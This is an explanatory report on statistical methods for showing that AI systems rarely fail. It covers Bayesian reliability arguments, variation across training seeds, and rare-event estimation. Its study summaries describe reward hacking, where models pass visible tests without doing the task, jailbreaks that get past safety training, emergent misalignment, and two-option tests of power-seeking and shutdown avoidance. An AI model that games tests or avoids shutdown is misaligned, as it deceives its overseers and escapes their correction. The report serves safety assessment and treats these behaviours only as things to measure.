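How far these limits apply to AI models depends on what stops people from testing more. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a large number of runs is easier to get than a large number of flying hours. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) noted that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing possible for ordinary software too. Confidence then depended more on whether the simulation was realistic and whether the test could recognise a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set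 a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove. The limit depends on the system, the claim, the confidence required and how much testing is feasible.

Some engineers went further and rejected failure probabilities for design faults altogether, fearing that the numbers would lead people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini replied that one benefit of using probabilities is that they show how little confidence the evidence justifies. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

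### Taking the worst case of what people believe

Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates, so people have to combine it with other knowledge, such as how carefully engineers designed a system. That knowledge is hard to turn into a prior. Zhao and colleagues point out that choosing a complete prior distribution usually adds assumptions that nobody can justify, and that with few or no failures these assumptions can determine the result.

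Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only a partial prior belief, for example that there is an 80% chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many priors are compatible with that belief. The method finds the one that gives the least favorable conclusion, so the assessor can claim that conclusion without defending a full prior.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a company that wants its cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor believes with probability θ that it has succeeded, and wants to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as humans. Let ε be the company's target rate and p the human rate. In the worst case, if the company has met its target, it has only just met it, which makes a clean record as unlikely as possible for a safe car. If it has missed the target, the cars are only just worse than human drivers, which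 makes a clean record as likely as possible for an unsafe car. After n miles without a fatality, the assessor's confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

An assessor who was 90% confident before the test needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, while one who was 10% confident needs 476 million. The sevenfold difference comes entirely from their initial confidence.

These beliefs also limit what the assessor can claim afterwards. An assessor who has stated a belief only about a target of 100 times safer than humans can never claim that the cars are safer than that, however many miles they drive without an incident.

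If fatalities do occur, the method becomes much stricter than the classical one. To show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers despite 43 fatalities, the assessor who started at 90% needs about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the classical method. The worst case is now that cars meeting the target almost never kill anyone, so every fatality is strong evidence that these cars have missed it.

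Calling an analysis conservative therefore means little unless the analysis states the claim it applies to. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior depends on the claim, the data and the statistical model. The worst prior for the claim "the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000" differs from the worst prior for "the next 1,000 runs will all succeed", and using one in place of the other can make the result too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026) also found, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, that conclusions can be dangerously optimistic when records count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, even if an assessor tries to use those records conservatively.

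### When a clean record lowers confidence

All these calculations assume that test outcomes are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when an assessor slightly doubts this. The model has two unknowns: the probability that a test fails, and the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If the second is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes.

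In their basic example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. Suppose the assessor also sees a 1% chance that the outcomes are positively correlated. Their formula then gives the following confidence in the claim:

| Tests without failure | Independence assumed | With 1% doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
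| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Confidence rises at first and then collapses, even though every test succeeds. Software that fails once in 100,000 uses would be expected to fail about ten times in a million tests, and if its outcomes are independent, it has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing them all. If its outcomes are perfectly correlated, the software passes or fails a whole series together, so even software that falls just short of the claimed reliability has a 99.99% chance of passing a series of any length. After enough tests without a failure, the 1% doubt about independence becomes the better explanation for the results.

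Salako and Zhao describe ordinary ways for something like perfect correlation to happen. The tests might all be unusually easy, the program that generates them might leave out the inputs that cause failures, or the check on the results might not detect failures. More tests of the same kind won't rule these out, so an assessor needs other evidence.

A long record without failures doesn't normally make software more likely to be unsafe. Confidence collapses here because the calculation assumes the worst case, in which every good system has a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 uses. If the assessor instead thinks there is a 70% chance that the software has no faults, confidence never collapses. With the same 1% doubt about correlation, it levels off at about 98.6%. Salako and Zhao think this belief can be reasonable for a simple reactor protection system but not for driverless cars, which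 rely on imperfect machine learning. Frontier models also rely on machine learning, so they are much closer to driverless cars than to reactor protection systems.

Small doubts about independence can matter long before the collapse. In another of Salako and Zhao's examples, software that can't be fault-free passes 100,000 tests. Assuming independence, the assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than about once in 21,000 uses. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, the assessor can claim at most, with the same confidence, that it fails less than once in ten uses.

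A few failures can, surprisingly, help build confidence in a claim. One failure among many successes shows that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated, so later successes count for more and confidence can eventually approach certainty. But each failure greatly increases the testing required, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessor's initial belief in correlation was too strong, confidence stays at zero however many successes follow.

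### Releasing in stages

Developers can also collect evidence after release. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) write that safety engineering traditionally assumes the first unit in use is already safe enough. They suspect that no practical amount of validation can show this for self-driving cars that use machine learning. They propose releasing a car when its expected safety is acceptable, even though the actual risk might be higher, and then using feedback to reduce the uncertainty quickly.

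Later work makes the stages more precise. Salako and Muhammad (2026) summarise a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, which calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period. Use is restricted at first, when the bound is weak, and expands as safe operation raises the bound.

Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a constant failure rate, increasing a system's exposure in stages does not change its chance of reaching a given total without failure. Suppose a system has run for a million hours without failure, and each stage adds 10% to its total exposure. The chance of getting through the next stage without failure is 1/1.1, or 91%. Reaching ten million hours takes about 24 such stages, and the chance of completing them all without failure is 10%, the same as in a single step.

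Staging by itself therefore doesn't make the first failure less likely, but it means that fewer copies are in use when the failure happens, and that the developer can stop and make changes before expanding further. This helps with incidents that people notice and can recover from. It helps much less if the first serious incident is irreversible, or if a flaw appears only when many copies are in use together.

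### What carries over to a new model

Zhao and colleagues consider a developer that replaces its system partway through. The first version of its car, A, has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which is enough to support the safety claim for an assessor who started out 90% confident that A met the target. The company then introduces version B, which it believes is no worse than A. The question is how many miles B must drive without a fatality before the assessor can make the same claim about it.

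| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A 1% doubt adds 19 million miles to what B needs because the worst case is now that A was almost perfect and B is slightly too dangerous, which A's clean record cannot rule out. With a 20% doubt, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did from the start, because the assessor had a strong prior belief that A met its target but has only a belief about B relative to A. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles for A increase the number that B needs, because they make it more likely that A was exceptionally safe and that B is not.

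Zhao and colleagues count a thoroughly retrained machine-learning component, a new software architecture, and a move to another country as changes of this kind. A new frontier model combines several such changes. Its training run produces new parameters, often from different data, and people then give it harder tasks than they gave its predecessor. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers usually build trust across versions by changing as little as possible each time. A new frontier training run is a much larger change than that approach allows.

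Even a repair can invalidate some of the evidence about a system's safety. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how harmful it might be, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) make the related point that redesigning a car after a fatality could make the data on earlier fatalities obsolete.

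However, evidence from earlier models can still apply to a new one, because the developer may keep the same safeguards, monitoring and training methods. Each earlier model is one case from which to judge them. Two products built on the same underlying model, such as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, share even more, so tests of one are good evidence about behaviour in the other that doesn't depend on the safeguards. Some of the later work that Salako and Muhammad (2026) summarise draws more from old evidence by using prior confidence that the software has no faults, but few people would have that confidence in a frontier model.

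If a developer's last model completed a million independent runs without an incident, the developer can be 95% confident that its incident rate under the same conditions is below about 3 in a million. If the developer is also 99% confident that the next model is no worse, there is still a 1% chance that it is worse and that the bound doesn't apply to it. Another million runs of the old model without an incident would lower the old model's bound to about 1.5 in a million, but they wouldn't reduce that 1% chance. To reduce it, the developer has to test the new model or find better reasons to think that the two are alike.

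## Experiments that repeat the same training

How a model turns out depends partly on chance. To measure how much, researchers train the same model several times and change only the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The seed sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data. If different seeds gave nearly identical models, one training run would be enough to judge a recipe, meaning the data, design and settings. The more the models differed, the more of what people observe in a frontier system would be due to chance and might not appear in the next training run.

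Researchers often skip these repeats because of the cost. *SPICE* (November 2026), a paper on pretraining language models, used one seed per configuration and spent the compute on tuning its settings instead. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Most existing repeats use small models or repeat only the fine-tuning.

### Average scores barely change

The basic measure of pretraining is the loss, which is lower when a model better predicts text it has not seen. Chance hardly affects the loss. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three separate samples of data had a loss of about 3, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 to 0.003 depending on the settings.

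Scores on tests of ability also vary fairly little when training is repeated. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models of 7 billion parameters, each on 210 billion tokens (pieces of words), changing only the parameters' starting values. This still seems to be the largest published set of full pretraining repeats. On HellaSwag, a test with about 10,000 questions, the models averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. On COPA, which has only 100 questions, they averaged 78.8% with a standard deviation of 2 points.

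*Physics of Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the data order was fixed. But HellaSwag was relatively stable there too, so the disagreement may come mostly from the choice of tests. An average score can also stay stable while results on individual tests vary. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score stayed between 54.0 and 54.5 across three seeds, while the effect of the studied method on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

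### Similar scores, different answers

Two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. The best public collection for studying this is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which has 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. *PolyPythias* found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds of the same size. It also measured how often models agreed on individual answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally popular options, two models gave the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since models this small are weak.

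Two of the 50 training runs were outliers. Both were models with 410 million parameters whose loss spiked suddenly during training. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14% for the share of outliers. If only the ten largest models are relevant, the interval is about 3% to 56%.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that PolyPythias models gave to each possible next token. They used five seeds per size and measured the difference between two models, p and q, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

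KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next token w, and the result is 0 if the two models give identical probabilities. Early in training the models became more alike, because they were all learning how common each word is. They then became less alike as they began to use context, although they were all getting better at predicting text. Later the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different from each other as they had started.

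After training, the models agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare tokens than they had before training. This matters for incident risk because serious incidents are more likely to come from unusual situations than from the ordinary text that dominates an average.

### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

In the results so far, most seeds give results close to a typical value. For some abilities, the results instead form two separate groups (a bimodal distribution). *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, some models handled the longer numbers well and others mostly failed.

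As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful seeds rose gradually. Someone who trained one model per size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough when only the probability of success had risen, while someone using different seeds could see smooth progress.

To study larger models without repeating the full training, Zhao, Qin and colleagues took finished Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further. They did this with 80 random resets per setting. When 10% of the training data came from a multiple-choice test, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or above. This is weaker evidence than full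 repeats, because the 80 models in each setting shared most of their starting parameters.

Larger models were not always more uniform across training runs. In a grammar experiment, the training examples of question formation fitted both the correct rule for forming English questions and a shortcut based on word order. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the shortcut. Since both rules fitted the training examples of question formation, those examples could not show which rule a model had learned. A safety test that resembles the training data could have the same weakness.

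Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the mechanism in the PolyPythias models. Attention is the part of a language model that determines which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the ability appeared abruptly and at different times for different seeds. Its appearance coincided with the model learning the relevant attention patterns. When the researchers copied those patterns into a slightly earlier version of the same model, it could immediately do most of the task.

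Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

### Why the average can describe no model

Suppose 30% of seeds produce a model with some harmful trait. A model with the trait acts on it in 80% of the runs where it could, and a model without it never does. The average rate over all seeds is 0.3 × 80% = 24%, but a developer that trains once has a 30% chance of getting a model with a rate of 80% and a 70% chance of getting one with a rate of zero.

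Tests of the finished model will soon show whether it has the trait. If it doesn't, the developer can rule out only that more than 95% of seeds produce the trait, at 95% confidence. If 30% of seeds produce it, the developer would need nine training runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it once or more, because the chance that all nine runs miss it is 0.7⁹, or about 4%.

The effective sample size shows the same problem. The correlation between two runs of the same model is the variance between models divided by the total variance of a single outcome:

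ρ = (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8²) / (0.24 × 0.76) ≈ 0.74

A million runs of one model then provide about as much information about the average rate across seeds as 1.4 independent runs. If every seed instead produced a model with a rate between 22% and 26%, the average could still be 24%, and one training run would be nearly enough to estimate it.

*hacktrace* (2026) studies reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. In its experiment, models wrote code that had to pass both visible and hidden tests. Training without a penalty for hacking, repeated with ten random seeds, produced seven models that hacked, two that collapsed and passed no tests, and one that was honest. Across the ten models, the average gap between the pass rate on the visible tests and the pass rate on all tests was 67 percentage points. Every hacking model had a gap of at least 88 points, and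 the other three had gaps of 8 points or less.

When trained with a penalty, two models hacked, one collapsed and seven were honest. The penalty seems to have made hacking less likely, but a developer who trained only once with it could still have got a model that hacked.

### How much safety behaviour varies

The most direct evidence on safety comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. The researchers took 1-billion-parameter models from 25 data recipes, with three pretraining seeds per recipe. They gave each model the same safety fine-tuning with two different seeds, which produced 150 models. They ran each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. They calculated how closely these rates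 matched between models, correcting for random variation among each model's answers.

| What the two models share | Correlation between their rates |
| --- | --- |
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Models with the same data but different pretraining seeds were almost as different as models with different data. Using the same seed made them only slightly more similar. When Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining for one data recipe twice with the original seed, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds. Chips can process the same calculation in slightly different ways, which seems to have been enough to produce a different model. These differences between models aren't visible in the loss. When *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026)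 repeated training runs of up to 720 million parameters with the same seed, the loss changed by at most 0.0029.

A model's overall rate of failing to refuse depended more on the data. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the fine-tuning seed for 19%, although the margins of error are wide. A single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points. The automatic judge missed many refusals, so the measured rates are too high, but human labels on four of the models confirmed that models from the same pretraining run were more alike.

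Chance in fine-tuning alone can also change how harmful a model is. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on harmless data, using five seeds for each combination of model and data. They gave each model 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap came from randomness in the answers. Fine-tuning itself made the models substantially more harmful in every case.

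*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. The largest had 671 billion parameters, more than any model in the other repeats. Two models showed the effect with both seeds, three with only one, and seven with neither.

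The seeds disagreed less than the three split results suggest, because Schreiber and Goldstein counted an effect only if it was statistically significant. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, became worse by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed, which was not significant, and by 2.06 points with the other, which was significant. The effect was in the same direction both times, so the seed may have changed only its size.

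Variation in a safety score can also come from an unreliable test, which is how van der Wal and colleagues explained the large variation in their gender-bias scores. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), however, found that one measure of gender bias depended on the pretraining seed in BERT, an early language model. The average scores for the different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.11, about twice what would be expected if the seed made no difference.

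### Would frontier models vary as much?

No published experiment has repeated a frontier training run. Each of Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models took about 9 × 10²¹ operations to pretrain, based on the common approximation of six operations per parameter per token. New York's threshold for a frontier model is more than 11,000 times higher. Any estimate of how much frontier training runs vary must therefore be extrapolated from much smaller runs.

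Variation may be smaller at the frontier. Larger PolyPythias models became more alike late in training and learned simple abilities earlier and more reliably. If an ability becomes almost certain to appear once a model is large enough, all frontier models should have the abilities that are now routine. Small experiments may also help predict larger ones. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the point at which detectable reward hacking became dominant varied substantially between repeats of the same recipe. Their simulator, which learned from a handful of smaller training runs, predicted the median onset for new recipes with an error of 11.3%.

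But those arguments apply best to things that every model eventually learns. Frontier models are the first ones large enough to acquire some abilities, and a model of that size may still be far from certain to acquire them. Making a model larger can also make a harmful trait more likely. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, only models above 200 billion parameters showed emergent misalignment with both seeds. Chang and colleagues found that seeds made a clear difference at all three sizes they tested. The correlation between different pretraining seeds was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. These changes are too small to suggest that the difference will disappear in larger models.

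Developers can also discard bad models, so released models may vary less than training runs do. That helps only with problems they can detect. In the *hacktrace* experiment without a penalty, a developer would easily have noticed the two models that collapsed. But a developer that chose the model with the best score on the visible tests would have picked one that hacked.

Repeating a frontier training run once would help, but it wouldn't measure the variation well. If a score follows a bell curve across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for its true standard deviation depends on the number of training runs as follows:

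| Training runs | Interval, as a multiple of the estimated standard deviation |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | no estimate possible |
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |

Researchers already face this problem when they repeat smaller training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters using three seeds and estimated a standard deviation in accuracy of 4.4 percentage points, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Two training runs would also often fail to show that a trait is present with some seeds and absent with others. If 30% of seeds produce the trait, there is a 58% chance that both models have it or neither does.

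Repeating only the fine-tuning would take much less computing, but it would leave out the variation from pretraining. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, pretraining accounted for about five-eighths of the variance in overall refusal rates that did not come from the data, and for nearly all of the difference in which prompts got past the safety training. Developers could instead repeat the full training of medium-sized models. Chang and colleagues report that each of the ten 7-billion-parameter models took about 15,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. Training all ten would use about nine minutes of the total computing capacity of a company with a million such chips.

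## Experiments that sample one finished model many times

Repeating a frontier training run is expensive, but running a finished model again costs very little. A tester can query the same model millions of times and count how often it misbehaves, so more sampling can give a precise estimate of even a small rate for that model. However, the rates that matter may be one in a million or lower, and a developer needs to know them before millions of people start using the model.

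### One answer or many

The test that needs the least compute asks each question once with the model's randomness turned off, so that it always picks the most likely next token. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some question 1% of the time with the randomness on. With it off, the model will probably give the same harmless answer however often the tester asks, but users who have it on will sometimes get a harmful one. With the randomness on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, in 16 samples, and about 95% in 300.

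Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that testing with the randomness off systematically underestimates rare dangerous answers. Their paper is a polemic, but this claim follows from the arithmetic. They also explain why turning the randomness off doesn't make an online model fully repeatable. Computers round numbers, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the other requests a chip is processing. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

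If a system will run with randomness turned off, testing it with one answer per question is reasonable, because almost all the variation in its answers will come from the inputs. For any other system, testers have to sample at the settings users will have.

### What it costs to count

If a behaviour has a small probability p, the relative standard error of an estimate of p from n independent runs is about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% requires about 100 occurrences, which takes about 100/p runs. That is 10 million runs for a rate of 1 in 100,000, and 100 billion for a rate of 1 in a billion.

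With fewer runs, the tester usually sees no failures and can state only an upper limit on the rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate of that misconduct could still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 cases per million runs.

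These experiments also need a way to judge every run. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000, ten million runs will produce about 1,000 false alarms and about ten real cases of a one-in-a-million behaviour.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Suppose a developer expects 100,000 queries of some kind but can test only 1,000, and none of the 1,000 produces the harmful behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from such a test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. Two queries that both got harmless answers might have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

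Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for Q(100) and Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) lies beyond the data. To get there, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern known as Gumbel, after converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

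ψ = −log(−log p)

If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, a Gumbel tail makes its logarithm approximately a straight line for high scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries. The line implies that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the test gives Q(100) = 10⁻⁴ and Q(1,000) = 10⁻³. In base 10, −log Q(n) has fallen from 4 to 3, so each further tenfold increase in n multiplies it by three-quarters.

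| Queries (n) | Q(n) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | forecast |

The same curve gives the share of queries above any chosen danger level. It also gives the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

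The total risk across many queries can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If 100,000 queries each independently have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They measured how the models responded to requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. They used small test sets, mostly of 100 to 1,000 queries, to forecast behaviour in much larger ones, and compared these forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

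| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger level | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better but imprecise. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Misses this large involved very small probabilities, since the average error in absolute terms was under two percentage points.

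In most of these tests the behaviour was a specific sentence or keyword chosen in advance, because researchers can calculate the chance of such an output from the model's token probabilities, without sampling. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Another test used two-option questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the standing instructions given to the model. The average error was 0.06, but it rose to 0.19 in the cases where a developer would need a forecast, which are those where no instruction in the test set had made the bad option the more likely one. Answers to two-option questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

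Even with a perfect curve, the result would depend partly on chance, because the riskiest of n future queries is a random draw. If Q(n) were known exactly, the probability that at least one of n queries exceeds it would be 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63%. In the experiments, the forecasts for the substances were too low only 34% of the time, so they tended to err on the side of caution. But the method gives a single figure that depends on ten queries and has no margin of error.

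### Importance sampling and subset simulation

The other way to avoid counting failures directly is importance sampling. The tester alters the model so that it fails more often. To correct for this, the tester weights each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose a model can fail in two ways. Failure A has a probability of 9 in a million and failure B 1 in a million, which makes 1 in 100,000 together. The altered model produces A in 9% of runs and B in 1%. Both are now 10,000 times as likely, so each failure gets a weight of 1/10,000. A thousand runs produce about 100 failures, and the estimate is

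100 × (1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 100,000

The standard error is about 10%. Counting would need 10 million runs for the same precision.

Now suppose the alteration makes B common, at 10% of runs, but leaves A as rare as before. A thousand runs will usually show about 100 cases of B and none of A. Each B has a weight of 1/100,000, so the estimate is 1 in a million, which is ten times too low, and the error can't be detected from the data. Occasionally a single A turns up with a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. These rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates, so the estimates are right on average even though nearly every one is wrong.

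Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages, using a score for how close each run came to failing. The tester draws a sample, finds the score that the top 10% reach, generates a new sample made up only of runs above that score, and repeats until the threshold is failure itself. Five stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with 20,000 samples per stage this takes about 100,000 samples, compared with 10 million for counting failures directly. The method's weak point is the score, because if some failures happen suddenly in runs that looked safe, the early stages discard the runs that would have led to them.

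### Probabilities too small to sample

The Alignment Research Center had posed the general problem earlier. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) called it low probability estimation. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property, given an exactly specified distribution of inputs, even when random sampling would never find a case.

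They were more concerned with the worst case than with everyday use. A behaviour that almost never occurs on one set of inputs can become much more likely when the inputs change. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them, but this deals only with what the search finds. A developer who could estimate the probability of the behaviour without first finding an example could train the model to lower that estimate. This would be a more general method, with adversarial training as a special case.

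Wu and Hilton estimated how often small language models would output a particular rare token. The models always gave their most likely next token, so only the inputs were random. One method was importance sampling over inputs. The other fitted a probability distribution to the scores the model gives possible next tokens, and calculated how often that distribution would put the rare token first. Importance sampling did better, and both methods did better than counting how often the token appeared in ordinary random samples. Wu and Hilton concluded that stronger guarantees about the worst case would need new methods.

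*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps their setting, with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One method it covers splits the model's internal state on each input into a part that favours the rare token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, so the method can estimate rates too low to measure from the inputs alone. But the combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent. The method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, a weaker condition, so its estimates can be biased.

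### The estimators of 2026

Several newer methods hold the input fixed and study the randomness in the model's answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) generates text through a series of small edits that move towards extreme outcomes, then reweights the results. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains an altered copy of the model for importance sampling. Reichherzer and colleagues measure how often a failure occurs in versions of the model where it is common, then extrapolate to the version where it is rare. Wang and colleagues use subset simulation with a score learned from examples.

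| Study | Language model | Source of the true rate | Accuracy | Saving over counting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dorman and colleagues | TinyStories, 8 million parameters | 4.2 million direct runs, which don't reach the rarest outcomes | probably the right order of magnitude | much rarer outcomes for the same amount of text |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, up to 2.6 billion | the models' own token probabilities | 95% of estimates within a factor of 15, from 128 runs (GPT-2) | over 800-fold, training included (GPT-2) |
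| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | direct counts of at least five failures | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three | about 1,000 judged runs in place of up to hundreds of thousands |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | a measured rate times an assumed share of attackers | 2.6% average error | about 100-fold in theory, at 1 in 100,000 |

Yang and colleagues have evidence for the rarest events, down to 1 in a billion, because they chose events whose rates they could check. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens. At every step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, including those it doesn't pick, so researchers can estimate how often a token will appear by adding up its probabilities over ordinary runs, without waiting for it to appear. This doesn't work for an event such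 as an agent deleting important data, so the new method is easiest to verify on the events that least need it.

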